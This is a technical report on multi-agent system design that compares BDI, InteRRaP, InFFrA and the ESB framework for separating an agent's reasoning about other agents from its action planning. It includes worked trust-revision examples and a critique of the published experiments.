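# Separating reasoning about other agents from action planning in multi-agent AI architectures

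## Social reasoning, practical reasoning and the case for separating them

A multi-agent system is a computer system in which several programs, called agents, act with some independence and affect one another's results, for example by trading, sharing work, competing or getting in each other's way. Each agent needs some picture of the others and a way of choosing its own actions. Many designs use the same mechanism for both jobs. Others divide them between a social component, which forms and revises beliefs about other agents, and a planner, which chooses the agent's actions. *A Computational Framework for Practical Social Reasoning* (Wallace and Rovatsos, 2015) describes a divided design that is more detailed than most, the Expectation-Strategy-Behaviour (ESB) framework, and presents it as a general way to build the social component.

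Suppose agent A does the purchasing for a small workshop, and a supplier's agent, B, has promised A a batch of gears by Thursday. The workshop needs the gears for a job on Friday. On Tuesday another agent, C, tells A that B missed a delivery last week. A now has to decide what to believe about whether B still intends to deliver, whether B can, and whether C's report is reliable. A also has to decide what to do. It could wait, ask B, order a second batch elsewhere at extra cost, or move the Friday job.

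Social reasoning is reasoning about other agents and the interaction with them, in order to fit one's own behaviour to theirs. Practical reasoning is deciding which goals to pursue and which actions to take. Answering the questions about B is social reasoning, and choosing between waiting and ordering elsewhere is practical reasoning. Wallace and Rovatsos use "social reasoning" more broadly, to include work that people do before any agent runs, such as designing the rules of an auction. Splitting an agent into components concerns only the reasoning the agent does during the interaction.

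A social belief is a belief about something in the interaction that an agent cannot observe directly. For example, agent A can observe messages, deliveries and missed deliveries, but not whether agent B intends to keep its promise. Wallace and Rovatsos's examples include other agents' intentions, preferences and capabilities, the stage that a joint plan has reached, and the norms and commitments in force. They admit that no precise definition exists, and the boundary is blurry. If A learns that the road from B's warehouse has flooded, that is a fact about the world, but it matters to A only because of what it implies about B. A designer who wants to keep social beliefs separate has to decide where to put such facts.

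Belief revision is how an agent changes its beliefs when it receives new information. C's report should probably make A less confident in B, and how much less depends on what A already thinks of C. "Belief" here does not imply consciousness. Rao and Georgeff (1995) point out in *BDI Agents* that beliefs can be represented as a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions.

A could keep revising its view of B for a long time. C may be a competitor of B with a reason to lie. B may have guessed that A would order elsewhere and put A's gears at the back of the queue. A worried message from A might change what B does. Thinking through these possibilities uses up the time A has before Thursday. Bounded rationality means deciding as well as limited time, memory and computation allow, so A needs some rule for when to stop thinking about B and act.

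### Where beliefs about others sit in a BDI agent

The established template for an agent like A is the BDI architecture, a design built on beliefs, desires and intentions, in which the agent commits to plans from a library. De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan (2020), in *BDI Agent Architectures*, trace it to the philosopher Michael Bratman. On his account practical reasoning begins with deliberation, which settles what state of affairs to bring about, and goes on to means-ends reasoning, which settles how. The program that runs a BDI agent repeats a short cycle. For A it would go like this:

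1. Observe. A collects new events, here the message from C.
2. Revise beliefs. A updates its store of beliefs in the light of those events.
3. Choose intentions. A searches its library for a plan that responds to the event and suits its current beliefs, and adopts it. Each plan carries a condition, such as "another supplier has gears in stock".
4. Act. A carries out the next step of an adopted plan, and the cycle starts again.

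A acquires beliefs about B through belief revision, and nothing distinguishes them from its other beliefs. De Silva and colleagues describe the beliefs of a BDI agent as its information about its environment, other agents and itself. "B is unreliable" is therefore stored alongside "the shelf is empty", and a plan can use either as its condition. BDI languages offer some help with information that comes from others. One of them, Jason, lets a programmer attach a source to each belief, so that A can record that its information about B came from C. Researchers have also extended Jason so that an agent can choose between conflicting conclusions based on how far it trusts the sources. But these features are for handling information in general, and the programmer still has to work out how A's view of B should change after a broken promise, a kept one or a long silence.

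BDI addresses bounded rationality, though mostly on the practical side. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) sketches an architecture in which an agent's plans limit its further reasoning. Once A has decided to wait for B, it need not keep reconsidering that decision. Rao and Georgeff argue for much the same approach, using the example of air-traffic management. The wind can change while the system is calculating a landing sequence, and again while the aircraft are flying it. A system that recalculates after every change spends its time calculating and may still end up with an outdated answer, while one that never recalculates will miss its landing times. They propose storing the current course of action as an intention and reconsidering it only when something significant happens.

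Rao and Georgeff apply commitment only to intentions, because in their view an agent has no direct control over its beliefs and desires. So A's commitment to waiting limits how often it reconsiders waiting, but not how long it spends working out what B is up to. This hardly matters for a belief like "the shelf is empty", which A can check with a single look, but beliefs about B can take much more work. The philosopher John Pollock writes in *Planning Agents* that rational agents in a complicated world may spend more time forming beliefs than deciding what to do, even though the beliefs serve those decisions.

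### Why take social reasoning out?

One of Wallace and Rovatsos's two reasons for separating social from practical reasoning is that a designer can then set limits specific to social reasoning. They give the example of an agent that permanently stops considering a partner once its trust in that partner can never recover. To establish that trust can never recover, the agent has to examine every rule by which trust could change and what might follow from each change. If the rules lead back into one another, this search may have no end. A designer can limit the search, for instance by having the agent look no further than the next ten interactions.

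Such a cap only makes sense if the program can distinguish beliefs about other agents from the rest. It cannot do so with an ordinary BDI store, and a limit on revising all beliefs might also stop A from noticing that the shelf is empty. In ESB, the designer labels the social beliefs, and the reasoning engine uses the labels to select which beliefs to include when it maps out possible futures. This is an argument for labels and a cap, both of which a programmer could add to a single reasoner. The weaker but still useful argument for a separate component is that it makes the cap easier to state and change.

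Their other reason is to help the people who write agents. Methods for trust, teamwork, norms and opponent modelling come from different research traditions and use different formalisms, so they are hard to compare, combine or reuse. Yet Wallace and Rovatsos see the same pattern in many of them. The agent holds a belief about something hidden, an observation confirms or contradicts it, and the agent revises the belief and changes its actions accordingly. Agent A follows this pattern when it lowers its trust in agent B after a late delivery, as does a card player when an opponent discards a card the player thought the opponent was collecting. If the pattern recurs, designers should not have to build it from scratch each time. A component made for it can also prompt them to specify parts they might forget, such as which observation should change the belief.

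Both reasons stem from a gap in the field that Rovatsos (2006) described in *Toward Practical Social Reasoning Architectures for Open Multiagent Systems*. BDI had become the de facto standard for designing deliberative agents, but researchers had failed to produce "an equally generic model of practical social reasoning". Many theories existed, but according to Wallace and Rovatsos (2010), in *Executing Specifications of Social Reasoning Agents*, they often specify what an agent should believe or how it should behave without specifying how this should affect the reasoning of an actual program. For example, a theory of promises might specify that agent A should trust agent B less after B breaks a promise, but not which of A's plans this should rule out.

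The complaint seems fair. Rao and Georgeff themselves argued that beliefs, desires and intentions were necessary, without calling them sufficient, and reported that researchers in sociology and distributed AI doubted that three attitudes were enough. But a separate component is only one possible remedy. Frank Dignum and colleagues instead extended BDI itself, adding norms and obligations to the things that can motivate an agent. Wallace and Rovatsos object that this commits every agent to one view of how social reasoning works. They want a "plugin" that can hold many such views.

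How much a plugin helps is partly an empirical question, and the evidence on it is thinner. Wallace and Rovatsos support their claim of generality with case studies they constructed themselves, on joint intentions, norms and a card game. These are decent evidence that one format can express quite different methods. However, they do not compare programmers who use the framework with programmers who don't, so Wallace and Rovatsos describe the saving in effort only as something they expect.

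### Separate in what sense?

People who call two parts of an agent "separate" may mean that they are separate in the design description, in the running code, or in what the system has learned. The parts can be separate in any one of these without being separate in the others.

Separation in the design description means that the designer specifies the rules for beliefs about others separately from the rules for action. Suppose a programmer writes A's policy on trusting suppliers as a list, then builds each item into the conditions of forty purchasing plans. The policy is separate in the design but not in the program, so anyone can read it and argue about it, but the programmer has to search through the plans to change it.

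Separation in the running code means that different parts of the program do the two jobs. ESB aims at both kinds of separation, since Wallace and Rovatsos offer it as a way of thinking about social reasoning, a specification language and a working engine that runs beside Jason. They contrast it with a system by Ranathunga, Cranefield and Purvis (2011), in which outside software connected to Jason monitors whether the agent's expectations about norms hold and passes the results back as beliefs. Although that system looks like ESB from the outside, all of the agent's own reasoning stays in its BDI plans, including whatever it concludes about a partner that broke a rule. A separate process is therefore weak evidence that a system separates social from practical reasoning.

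Even ESB does not fully separate social reasoning from practical reasoning. When Wallace and Rovatsos rebuilt an existing architecture for agents that reason about norms, they found that an obligation has to make the agent select a suitable plan as well as change a belief. They had to rewrite the plans so that each one declares its effects, and they had to extend the BDI reasoner. They conclude that an implementation has to cross the boundary wherever a social reasoning method affects general practical reasoning.

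Separation in what is learned matters once training produces the components, so it does not come up in ESB, where a person writes the rules. Suppose A consists of two neural networks, one meant to predict B and one that chooses A's actions, and A's developers train them together on the workshop's profits alone. Although the code has two modules, nothing in the training requires the first network's output to be a prediction about B, and it may become whatever signal helps the second network. If the developers instead train the predictor by itself, on records of what suppliers did, they have much better grounds for reading its output as a belief about B. Conversely, a single network could develop a distinct internal part that tracks other agents, although nobody designed one.

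In any of these senses, "separate" means little until the designer specifies what the social component takes as input, how much it computes and what it passes to the planner. The input is easy to get wrong. A's social component needs C's message and B's delivery record, but it may also need A's own plans, since B might behave differently if A orders elsewhere. Without those plans, it will predict B's behavior as if B did not respond to A. A cap like the ten interactions is one way to specify how much the component computes.

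Wallace and Rovatsos limit the social component's output to adding and removing beliefs, although they note that it could in principle trigger actions or intentions directly. They prefer this restriction because it gives "a clean interface" and leaves the planner's own procedures unchanged. But such an interface can pass on too little information. De Silva and colleagues describe a BDI design by Coelho and Nogueira (2015), not made specifically for social reasoning, in which a probabilistic model interprets what the agent perceives but passes on only the most probable interpretation. Suppose A's social component works the same way, a failed Friday job costs the workshop 100, and a second batch of gears costs 20 and is certain to arrive. If B has a 95% chance of delivering, waiting costs 5 on average and A should wait. If the chance is 60%, waiting costs 40 on average and A should order the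 second batch. The planner receives "B will deliver" in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

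## Earlier designs: planning layers and interaction frames

Two designs that predate ESB separate reasoning about other agents from action planning at different points, which affects what the planner learns about those agents. InteRRaP divides an agent into layers that plan with increasing effort, and only the top layer can use beliefs about what other agents want. InFFrA leaves the agent's planner unchanged and adds a component that records past conversations and uses them to decide what to say next.

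### InteRRaP's three layers

*The Agent Architecture InteRRaP* (Müller and Pischel, 1993) proposed an architecture for agents that have to react quickly, plan ahead and interact with one another. Its test case was a simulated loading dock, a grid on which robot forklifts carry boxes between trucks and shelves. Each forklift senses only a small area, perhaps just the square in front of it, but can exchange messages with the others.

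The behaviour-based layer holds ready-made patterns of behaviour, including reflexes, such as stopping when something is in the way, and routines, such as driving to a landmark. The local planning layer makes plans for the agent alone. In the loading dock, it mostly does this by picking a plan from a library and expanding it step by step. The cooperative planning layer makes joint plans, which assign steps to several agents.

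Each layer has its own store of knowledge. The world model contains facts about the surroundings, including where other forklifts are. The mental model contains the agent's own goals and intentions, and the social model contains its beliefs about other agents' goals, skills and commitments. A layer can read only its own store and those below it. So for the behaviour-based layer, another forklift is just a moving obstacle. The local planning layer can also work out whether that obstacle blocks the agent's own goals, but only the cooperative planning layer can consider where the other forklift is trying to go.

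*Unifying Control in a Layered Agent Architecture* (Fischer, Müller and Pischel, 1994) defines two kinds of conflict between forklifts. A collision threatens when the agent is moving and the square ahead is not free. A mutual blocking conflict exists when two forklifts face each other and the agent intends to move to the other's square and believes that the other intends to move to its own. The behaviour-based layer can detect a threatened collision by matching a simple pattern against the world model. Recognising a mutual block requires all three stores, and working out the other forklift's goal may take slow deduction or an exchange of messages, so it makes sense to keep that work out of the behaviour-based layer, which has to brake in time.

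### One conflict, up the layers and back down

*Integrating Agent Interaction into a Planner-Reactor Architecture* (Müller and Pischel, 1994) traces one conflict through the whole agent. Forklift i is driving along a narrow corridor between two shelves, and forklift j blocks its way.

1. The behaviour-based layer of i recognises a conflict and asks the local planning layer to resolve it.
2. The local planning layer has no single-agent plan for a blocked shelf corridor, so it passes the problem up.
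3. The cooperative planning layer adds what it knows about j's goals, classifies the situation and uses the class to look up joint plans in a library. It scores each plan by the worth of the goals it achieves minus the cost of its steps.
4. The two forklifts negotiate. In the simplest case j accepts the first proposal, but they may revise the plan several times before both find it good enough. Here they agree that i will move aside to the north, both will drive ahead, and i will then move back to the south.
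5. The cooperative planning layer extracts i's part and adds messages to keep the two forklifts in step. The result is an ordinary single-agent plan: move aside, tell j that the way is free, drive ahead, wait for j's message, move back.
6. The local planning layer carries out this plan by activating patterns of behaviour, which produce the actual movements.

The lower layers stay active throughout, so i can still stop for an obstacle while it negotiates.

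This design limits social reasoning without a numerical cap. In the basic flow of control, an agent considers another agent's goals only when it has no adequate plan of its own. The designer can also set a minimum quality for local plans, so that a forklift whose only local plan is a very long detour will try cooperation instead.

The local planning layer of i receives a plan from the layer above, but no information about what j wants or why the two agreed to swap places. It does not need that information, because the layer that holds the beliefs also makes the decision. This avoids the problem of the purchasing agent whose planner receives "B will deliver" without a probability. However, if j breaks down halfway, i's local planning layer keeps waiting for a message and cannot consult the social model to judge whether j is slow or stuck. The designer would have to add a time limit or another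 way of sending the problem back up.

In this report's terms, the cooperative planning layer is only partly a social component, because it both holds beliefs about other agents and uses those beliefs in practical reasoning. The belief side is less developed. Fischer and colleagues give an algorithm for revising the world model, in which a new observation replaces any older belief that conflicts with it, and they prove that the algorithm always finishes. They leave revision of the social model outside the paper's scope. The replacement rule works well for a forklift's position but would work poorly for a supplier's reliability, since one late delivery would replace a belief based on years of punctual ones.

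### What the loading-dock experiments measured

Fischer and colleagues tested five types of forklift on a grid of 15 by 20 squares with six shelves and one truck. They ran groups of four, eight and twelve forklifts, with 50, 100 and 150 tasks respectively, and each group had forklifts of only one type. They repeated each experiment ten times for the two smaller groups and five times for the largest.

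The random walker chose every action at random. Two behaviour-based types headed roughly towards their goals without planning a route, and resolved blocks either by moving at random for a while or by trying to dodge. Two planning types worked out routes; one resolved blocks by dodging, and the other used joint plans in the shelf corridors and local rules elsewhere.

| Type of forklift | Actions per completed task (4 / 8 / 12 forklifts) | Tasks completed (4 / 8 / 12 forklifts) |
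|---|---|---|
| Random walker | 1,071 / 1,078 / 1,110 | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Behaviour-based, random moves when blocked | 79 / 153 / 560 | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Behaviour-based, dodging | 61 / 114 / 190 | 100% / 98.6% / 97.0% |
| Local planner, dodging | 54 / 111 / 218 | 100% / 96.0% / 88.7% |
| Local planner, joint plans | 51 / 80 / 168 | 100% / 94.0% / 87.3% |
| Local planner, joint plans, counting messages as actions | 58 / 130 / 321 | 100% / 94.0% / 87.3% |

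The two planning types differ only in how they resolve conflicts, so comparing them is close to an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component to measure what it contributes. Joint plans saved about 28% of physical actions with eight forklifts and 23% with twelve. But if a message counts as much as a movement, the joint planners did worse than the dodging planners at every group size. The value of the top layer therefore depends on how many resources communication uses. For real forklifts, sending a message presumably uses far fewer resources than driving a square, which favours joint plans.

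The completion rates are less encouraging. With twelve forklifts, the joint planners failed at about one task in eight, while the crude behaviour-based types completed nearly all of theirs. That rate understates the joint planners' problems. Their negotiation protocol could not handle several conflicts at once, and a forklift caught in them stayed stuck for the rest of the run. It recorded only one failure because the others took over its remaining work. This is a weakness of one protocol, which Fischer and colleagues were already replacing, and it doesn't show that reasoning about others is useless when there are many agents. The experiments also provide little evidence about layering itself, since they include no unlayered agent with the same abilities.

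### InFFrA and the interaction frame

In *Computational Interaction Frames*, Rovatsos (2004) considers open systems, where agents have different owners and, unlike forklifts built by one team, can't be expected to negotiate in good faith. They may ignore a protocol or use it to mislead. Rovatsos argues that an agent in such a system should learn from experience what usually follows a message, rather than take the message's official meaning for granted.

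Rovatsos, Weiss and Wolf (2002), in *An Approach to the Analysis and Design of Multiagent Systems*, introduced an abstract architecture called the Interaction Frames and Framing Architecture (InFFrA), which they also used to analyse and improve an existing opponent classifier, AdHoc. InFFrA draws on the sociological idea that people recognise a situation as a familiar type, such as haggling or asking a favour, and act accordingly. An interaction frame is a stored pattern of interaction with its conditions and a record of past cases. The agent compares its current conversation with the frame it is using, and keeps or replaces the frame depending on whether it still fits and serves the agent's goals. It then uses the frame to choose its next move.

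A later formal version, m2InFFrA, makes this precise enough to program, for conversations in which two agents take turns. Rovatsos, Fischer and Weiss (2005), in *An Integrated Framework for Adaptive Reasoning About Conversation Patterns*, give a small example of a frame:

- **Sequence of steps:** A asks B to do X (5 times), then B does X (3 times).
- **Past cases:** twice, agent a asked agent b to pay 100 dollars. Once, b asked a to pay an amount that the frame leaves open.
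- **Conditions:** in each case, the agent that received the request was able to do what the other asked.

A and B are roles that any two agents can fill, and X stands for any action. The numbers mean that the first step occurred five times and the second followed in three of those cases. Rovatsos, Rahwan and colleagues (2005) explain in *Practical Strategic Reasoning and Adaptation in Rational Argument-Based Negotiation* that the two requests without a second step would normally belong to another frame.

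The frame records what agents did. It contains no statement such as "b is trustworthy" or "b intends to pay", so any belief about b's intentions is implicit in the counts.

### From the conversation so far to the next message

Suppose agent a has just asked agent b for 100 dollars. Agent a first discards every frame whose opening steps don't match the conversation so far. In the remaining frames, it fills in the variables that the conversation has already settled, so A becomes a, B becomes b, and X becomes the payment. It then rules out any way of completing a frame that requires conditions it believes don't hold. If a believes that b has no money, it can't use the frame above to continue the conversation.

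The agent can now estimate how the conversation will end. Write $w$ for the messages so far, $w'$ for a possible ending, $F$ for a frame and $\vartheta$ for a way of filling in its variables. Then

$$P(w' \mid w) = \sum_{F,\,\vartheta} P(\vartheta \mid F, w)\, P(F \mid w),$$

where the sum covers every frame and filling that would produce exactly $w$ followed by $w'$. The chance of each frame comes from its counters. If the two unsuccessful requests ended in refusals, and no other frames match, the counters give payment a probability of 60% and refusal 40%. When a frame still leaves something open, such as the size of a counter-offer, the agent weights each possible value by how closely it resembles past cases and how often those cases occurred.

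The 60% comes from every agent that has filled the role of B, including agent a itself in one case. A buyer deciding whether to rely on a particular supplier would want that supplier's record. The notation allows a frame to name a specific agent, but each such frame would contain fewer cases.

In principle an agent could combine these estimates across all its frames and choose the message with the highest expected utility. Rovatsos and colleagues reject this on grounds of bounded rationality. Their agent activates one frame at a time and searches only among the choices which that frame leaves open. Some of these choices belong to the agent ($\vartheta_s$) and others to its partner ($\vartheta_p$), so the agent picks its own to maximise

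$$\sum_{\vartheta_p} u(\text{remaining steps under } \vartheta_s, \vartheta_p)\; P(\vartheta_p \mid \vartheta_s, F, w),$$

where $u$ estimates how useful the remaining messages and actions would be. Take a frame in which one website asks another for a link, the other makes a counter-offer, and the first accepts. Links carry numerical ratings, and suppose that a link is worth its rating. If past cases suggest that asking for a 4 leads equally often to an offer of 3 or 1, that request is worth 2 on average. If asking for a 3 leads to a 2 four times out of five and otherwise to a 1, it is worth 1.8. The agent asks for a 4.

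This calculation assumes that the conversation will follow the frame to its end. It accounts for how the partner might fill in the frame, but not for the chance that the partner will quit partway through. The agent has to consider that risk when it chooses the frame.

An agent changes frame when the conversation departs from the expected steps, when the frame's conditions stop holding, or when even its best remaining choice is no longer expected to yield positive utility. Otherwise it stays in the current frame, even though another might now be slightly better. Rovatsos, Fischer and Weiss (2004), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Communicating Agents*, accept this loss because staying keeps the search manageable and because an agent that sticks to familiar patterns is easier for others to predict and depend on.

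### Learning which frame to choose

To choose between frames, the agent uses reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives rewards and gradually estimates how good each action is in each situation. Learning the value of every individual message would take far too long, so Rovatsos and colleagues treat a whole frame as one extended action, which reinforcement learning researchers call an option. An option consists of the situations in which the agent may start it, a rule for acting while it runs, and a rule for when to stop. Each part has a counterpart in a frame:

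- The agent may start a frame if there is at least one way to complete it that fits the conversation and the agent's beliefs.
- While the frame is active, the agent sends the message that the calculation above recommends.
- The agent stops when no possible completion remains, or when the frame has become undesirable.

After using frame $o$ for $\tau$ steps, starting in situation $s$ and ending in $s'$, the agent updates its estimate of the frame's value:

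$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma^{\tau} \max_{o'} Q(s',o')\right].$$

Here $r$ is the reward collected while following the frame, $\alpha$ sets how strongly one experience changes the estimate, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The value in brackets is that reward plus the discounted value of the best frame available next. If a frame for a certain kind of request keeps ending in refusal, its value falls and the agent uses it less. Early in learning, the agent also tries frames that look inferior, in case they turn out well.

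A "situation" has to be fairly general for this to work, because the same conversation rarely happens twice. In the link-exchange experiments, the learner describes a conversation by the link changes under discussion, with the names removed. For example, one agent's offer to delete its link to a third site becomes "the initiator lowers a link to a third party that I like". The learner can then use what it learned with one partner when it talks to another. Rovatsos and colleagues designed this description by hand for the task, and they call the general problem of finding such descriptions largely unresolved.

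### The link-exchange experiments

LIESON is a simulation in which agents represent websites. Each agent has private opinions of the other sites and can add links, delete them or change their public ratings. An agent gains when its own site and the sites it likes become more popular. Agents see only part of the link network, which may change while they are talking. They can break an agreement, or make the agreed change and reverse it later.

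Each agent has an ordinary BDI reasoner that predicts the effects of link changes and ranks the agent's goals. When a goal requires another agent to act, the m2InFFrA component conducts the conversation. Rovatsos and colleagues gave it six frames. Three end in agreement: the partner grants the request, grants a different one, or grants the original in return for a favour. The other three end in rejection, either at once or after a counter-proposal, which is either a different request or a favour in return.

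Rovatsos and colleagues compared ten frame-using agents with ten plain BDI agents over about 800 rounds, averaging the results of ten runs. The plain agents could also send requests, and the recipient added each request to its own queue of goals as if it were its own. After a while the plain agents stopped carrying out one another's requests, found nothing profitable to do alone, and settled into a fixed state. The average and best frame-using agents did better than their plain counterparts, while the weakest did about as well as the weakest plain agent. Individual frame-using agents also differed more from one another. Rovatsos and colleagues publish the utilities as curves without exact values, and concede that the gap might not look striking at first glance.

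They also calculated two reference points. In one, every site links to every other and publishes its honest opinion. In the other, which scores slightly higher, sites don't link to those they dislike. The frame-using agents' average utility lay between the two, which Rovatsos and colleagues take as a sign that the agents were strategically concealing opinions. That inference seems weak, because an average can fall between two benchmarks for many reasons.

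More importantly, the frame-using agents learned from experience and could reject, make counter-offers and trade favours, while the plain agents could only ask. Some or all of the gain may therefore come from the wider range of messages, which a programmer could also have provided by writing the same six conversation patterns into the BDI agents' plans. A fairer test would have included BDI agents with those plans, along with agents that used frames without learning. The experiment does show that a separate conversation component can work alongside an existing BDI reasoner. In a later LIESON study on negotiation with arguments, Rovatsos and colleagues report performance comparable to that of simple proposals, under much stricter constraints on what agents may say.

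### Where each boundary helps and where it breaks

InteRRaP separates reasoning by level of planning, while InFFrA separates it by kind of knowledge. In InteRRaP, the forklift's top layer takes over when a problem is too hard for the layers below, and most such problems happen to involve other agents. In InFFrA, the website's social component takes over when a goal involves another agent, even if the conversation is easy.

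InteRRaP's boundary suits agents that must react in real time and seldom need to reason about each other. It works less well when beliefs about other agents should affect ordinary decisions. A forklift choosing a route would benefit from knowing that another is about to enter the same corridor, but its local planning layer cannot read the other's goal. In the basic flow of control, the agent plans its route, meets the other forklift and only then reasons about where the other one is going. A designer could copy beliefs about other agents into the world model, but each exception weakens the rule that orders the layers.

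InFFrA's boundary lets a designer add a new kind of conversation by supplying another frame, without rewriting the plans for physical action. InFFrA also copes with partners that don't follow the rules, because the agent learns from what they do. But m2InFFrA deals only with conversations between two agents and needs enough of them to learn from, so it would be little help to a purchasing agent placing one large order with a new supplier. An agent that competes with others for the same shelf space without communicating has no conversation to match against a frame.

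In both designs, the social component does more than form beliefs. In InteRRaP it passes a finished plan to the local planner, and in InFFrA it chooses the next message, using utility estimates that draw on the agent's wider knowledge. ESB comes closer to limiting the social component to forming beliefs, and leaves the choice of action to the planner.

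## Expectations and behaviour rules: how beliefs about others are formed and used

An ESB designer writes two sets of rules about other agents. Expectations govern what the agent believes about others and when it revises those beliefs. Behaviour rules turn the beliefs into input for the planner. For example, an expectation might lower purchasing agent A's trust in supplier B after a late delivery, and a behaviour rule might then stop A from sending B confidential drawings.

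### The parts of an expectation

In everyday speech an expectation is a prediction. In ESB it is a conditional social belief together with an observable test and a response to each outcome. Wallace and Rovatsos write it as a tuple with seven parts, given here in lower-case letters to avoid confusion with agents A, B and C:

$$(n,\ a,\ c,\ \varphi,\ t,\ \rho^+,\ \rho^-)$$

- **Name** ($n$): a label by which other expectations can refer to this one.
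- **Holder** ($a$): the agent that has the expectation, here A.
- **Condition** ($c$): what A must believe for the expectation to apply, such as "I have an order with B".
- **Expected belief** ($\varphi$): the social belief itself, such as "B is fairly trustworthy".
- **Test** ($t$): something A can observe that bears on the belief, such as "B delivers on time".
- **Positive response** ($\rho^+$): what changes if the test succeeds.
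- **Negative response** ($\rho^-$): what changes if the test fails.

A needs the test because it cannot observe whether B is trustworthy. The designer has to choose an observable stand-in, such as on-time delivery, and may choose badly. B could be trustworthy and still deliver late because of a flooded road.

A response can only add expectations to the current set or remove them from it, so it cannot edit an expected belief. To raise A's trust in B by one level, the response removes the expectation containing the old level and adds one containing the new level.

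An expectation is active if it belongs to the set in force, and current if it is active and A believes its condition holds. A adopts the expected belief only while the expectation is current. For example, A's expectation that B will be late whenever B is handling a rush order may stay active all year, but it is current only when A believes that B has a rush order. Test responses change which expectations are active, and any change in A's other beliefs can change which active expectations are current.

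### The meaning in temporal logic

Wallace and Rovatsos define expectations in an existing logic that combines belief, desire and intention with time. If $E$ is the set of active expectations, each member has to satisfy

$$\mathbf{A}\square\Big[(\mathrm{Bel}\,c \Rightarrow \mathrm{Bel}\,\varphi)\ \mathcal{W}\ \big((\mathrm{Bel}\,t \wedge \mathbf{A}{\bigcirc}\,\alpha_{E^+}) \vee (\mathrm{Bel}\,\neg t \wedge \mathbf{A}{\bigcirc}\,\alpha_{E^-})\big)\Big].$$

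$\mathrm{Bel}$ means "the holder believes", and the bold $\mathbf{A}$ means "on every possible future path" (it does not refer to agent A). The square means "always" and the circle means "at the next moment". $\alpha_{E^+}$ is true when the active set is the one that results from the positive response, and $\alpha_{E^-}$ likewise for the negative response.

While the test is unresolved, A believes $\varphi$ whenever it believes $c$. Once A believes that the test succeeded, the positive response determines the next active set. If A instead comes to believe that it failed, the negative response does. The symbol $\mathcal{W}$ is a weak "until", so the test may never resolve. If B never delivers and A never concludes that B has failed to deliver, A can keep its belief in B indefinitely.

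Taken literally, the outer "always" would keep an expectation in force even after a response had removed it. This is presumably a notation error, since the verbal explanation ends with the update, and an inactive expectation in the program no longer produces a belief.

### Trust in a supplier, event by event

Wallace and Rovatsos illustrate the framework with a small trust mechanism that has five levels: ++, +, 0, − and −−. Trust starts at 0 with the first interaction. A good interaction raises it by one level and a bad one lowers it by two. If a witness whose own trust level is above 0 reports a bad experience, trust falls by one level.

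Here is how A's trust in B would change over an invented series of events. A trusts witness C at level + and witness D at level 0.

| Event | Change | A's trust in B afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A places its first order with B | starting value | 0 |
| B delivers on time | up one | + |
| C reports that B missed a delivery | down one | 0 |
| D reports that B missed a delivery | none | 0 |
| B delivers on time | up one | + |
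| B delivers late | down two | − |
| C reports another missed delivery | down one | −− |

At the start, the active expectation has "trust in B is 0" as its expected belief and "a positive interaction" as its test. When B delivers on time, the positive response replaces this expectation with a similar one whose trust level is +. If the first delivery had been late, the new trust level would have been −−.

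Separate expectations handle complaints. Their condition is that A trusts the witness, and their test is the witness's report. A does not trust D enough to meet this condition, so D's report changes nothing. The negative response is empty, so A does not raise its trust in B just because C has no complaint.

ESB has no operation for "subtract one level". A response must specify the expectation it removes, so a complaint at level + needs a different response from a complaint at level 0. A direct encoding for one supplier and one witness takes five expectations for the trust levels and four for the complaints, since trust cannot fall below −−. This is manageable, but more work than one would expect from the two English sentences.

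### Behaviour rules about the present

A behaviour rule adds a belief to the planner's store, or removes one, when the expectations meet the rule's condition. The example rules include "if trust is negative, don't send sensitive information", "if trust is −−, don't interact" and "if A trusts one agent more than another, prefer the first". In the series above, the ban on sensitive information takes effect after the late delivery, and the ban on interaction takes effect after C's last report.

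Under the formal definition, a belief that a rule adds stays in the store until something removes it. If B's trust rose from − back to 0, A would therefore keep withholding drawings unless the designer had also written a rule to lift the ban.

Short lists of rules can also have surprising results when they work together. A new supplier starts at 0, so a single late delivery sends it straight to −− and A stops dealing with it. Only good interactions raise trust, and A no longer has any with that supplier, so the exclusion is permanent. A long-standing supplier can be excluded too. If it delivers on time nine times out of ten, each delivery is independent of the others and nobody complains about it, it would reach −− after about 93 deliveries on average. The workshop may well not want to ban a supplier with a 90% record. ESB doesn't prevent this mistake, but it puts the rules that cause it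 in one place, where a designer can calculate their combined effect.

### Behaviour rules about the future

The ban on interaction leaves B on A's list of suppliers, so A has to consider and reject B every time it needs gears. The discard rule saves that time by removing a partner for good once its trust is −− and can never recover.

A needs to know more than its present trust level to decide whether to discard B. Suppose two purchasing agents have the same beliefs about B, with trust at −−, but one has an extra expectation that restores trust to 0 when B passes an independent audit. Only the agent without this expectation should discard B. An agent therefore has to project its own rules forwards, from the active expectations to those that each possible test outcome would activate, and so on. ESB represents these possibilities as an expectation graph, and a reasoning strategy limits how much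 of the graph the agent considers.

Designers write the conditions of such rules in computation tree logic, a standard logic for branching futures that can express "on every path, always" and "on some path, eventually". For example, "trust can never rise above −−" becomes "on every path, trust in B is always −−".

This makes the rules precise, but a designer might not realise that the projection follows only the responses in expectations and leaves out behaviour rules. Wallace and Rovatsos argue that B's trust cannot recover from −− because A will no longer interact with B. That is true of the agent as a whole, but the ban on interaction is a behaviour rule, so the projection ignores it. If the expectation for level −− resembles the others, it contains a positive response that raises trust to −. The projection then includes a future in which B makes a good delivery, and the rule for discarding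 B never takes effect. To prevent this, the designer has to delete that response or choose a reasoning strategy that ignores good interactions.

Under another example rule, A discards a supplier if A will always trust some other supplier more. Wallace and Rovatsos suggest that this condition holds once A prefers the other supplier, because the neglected one can no longer gain trust. But the preferred supplier can still lose trust. If it is at + and the neglected supplier, B, is at 0, one late delivery takes the preferred supplier to −, below B, so A would have discarded B too early.

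The designer also has to decide what to treat as a condition and what to treat as a test, because only tests and responses create steps in the projection. Wallace and Rovatsos's version of joint intentions shows the difference. Two agents have a joint intention when both are committed to a goal and to telling each other if they achieve it or it becomes impossible or irrelevant. Wallace and Rovatsos encode the messages in which one agent requests a joint action and the other agrees as conditions, so, as they acknowledge, the agent cannot base a decision on what its partner may say later. They add a rule that the agent should request a joint action only if a joint intention is possible in the future. But the projection cannot predict conditions, so it counts an active expectation as a possible future belief whether or not its condition will ever hold. A joint intention therefore looks possible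 even with a partner that always refuses, and the rule excludes nobody. Wallace and Rovatsos say the rule would be useful if the agent had extra information about who never agrees.

### Running beside a BDI planner

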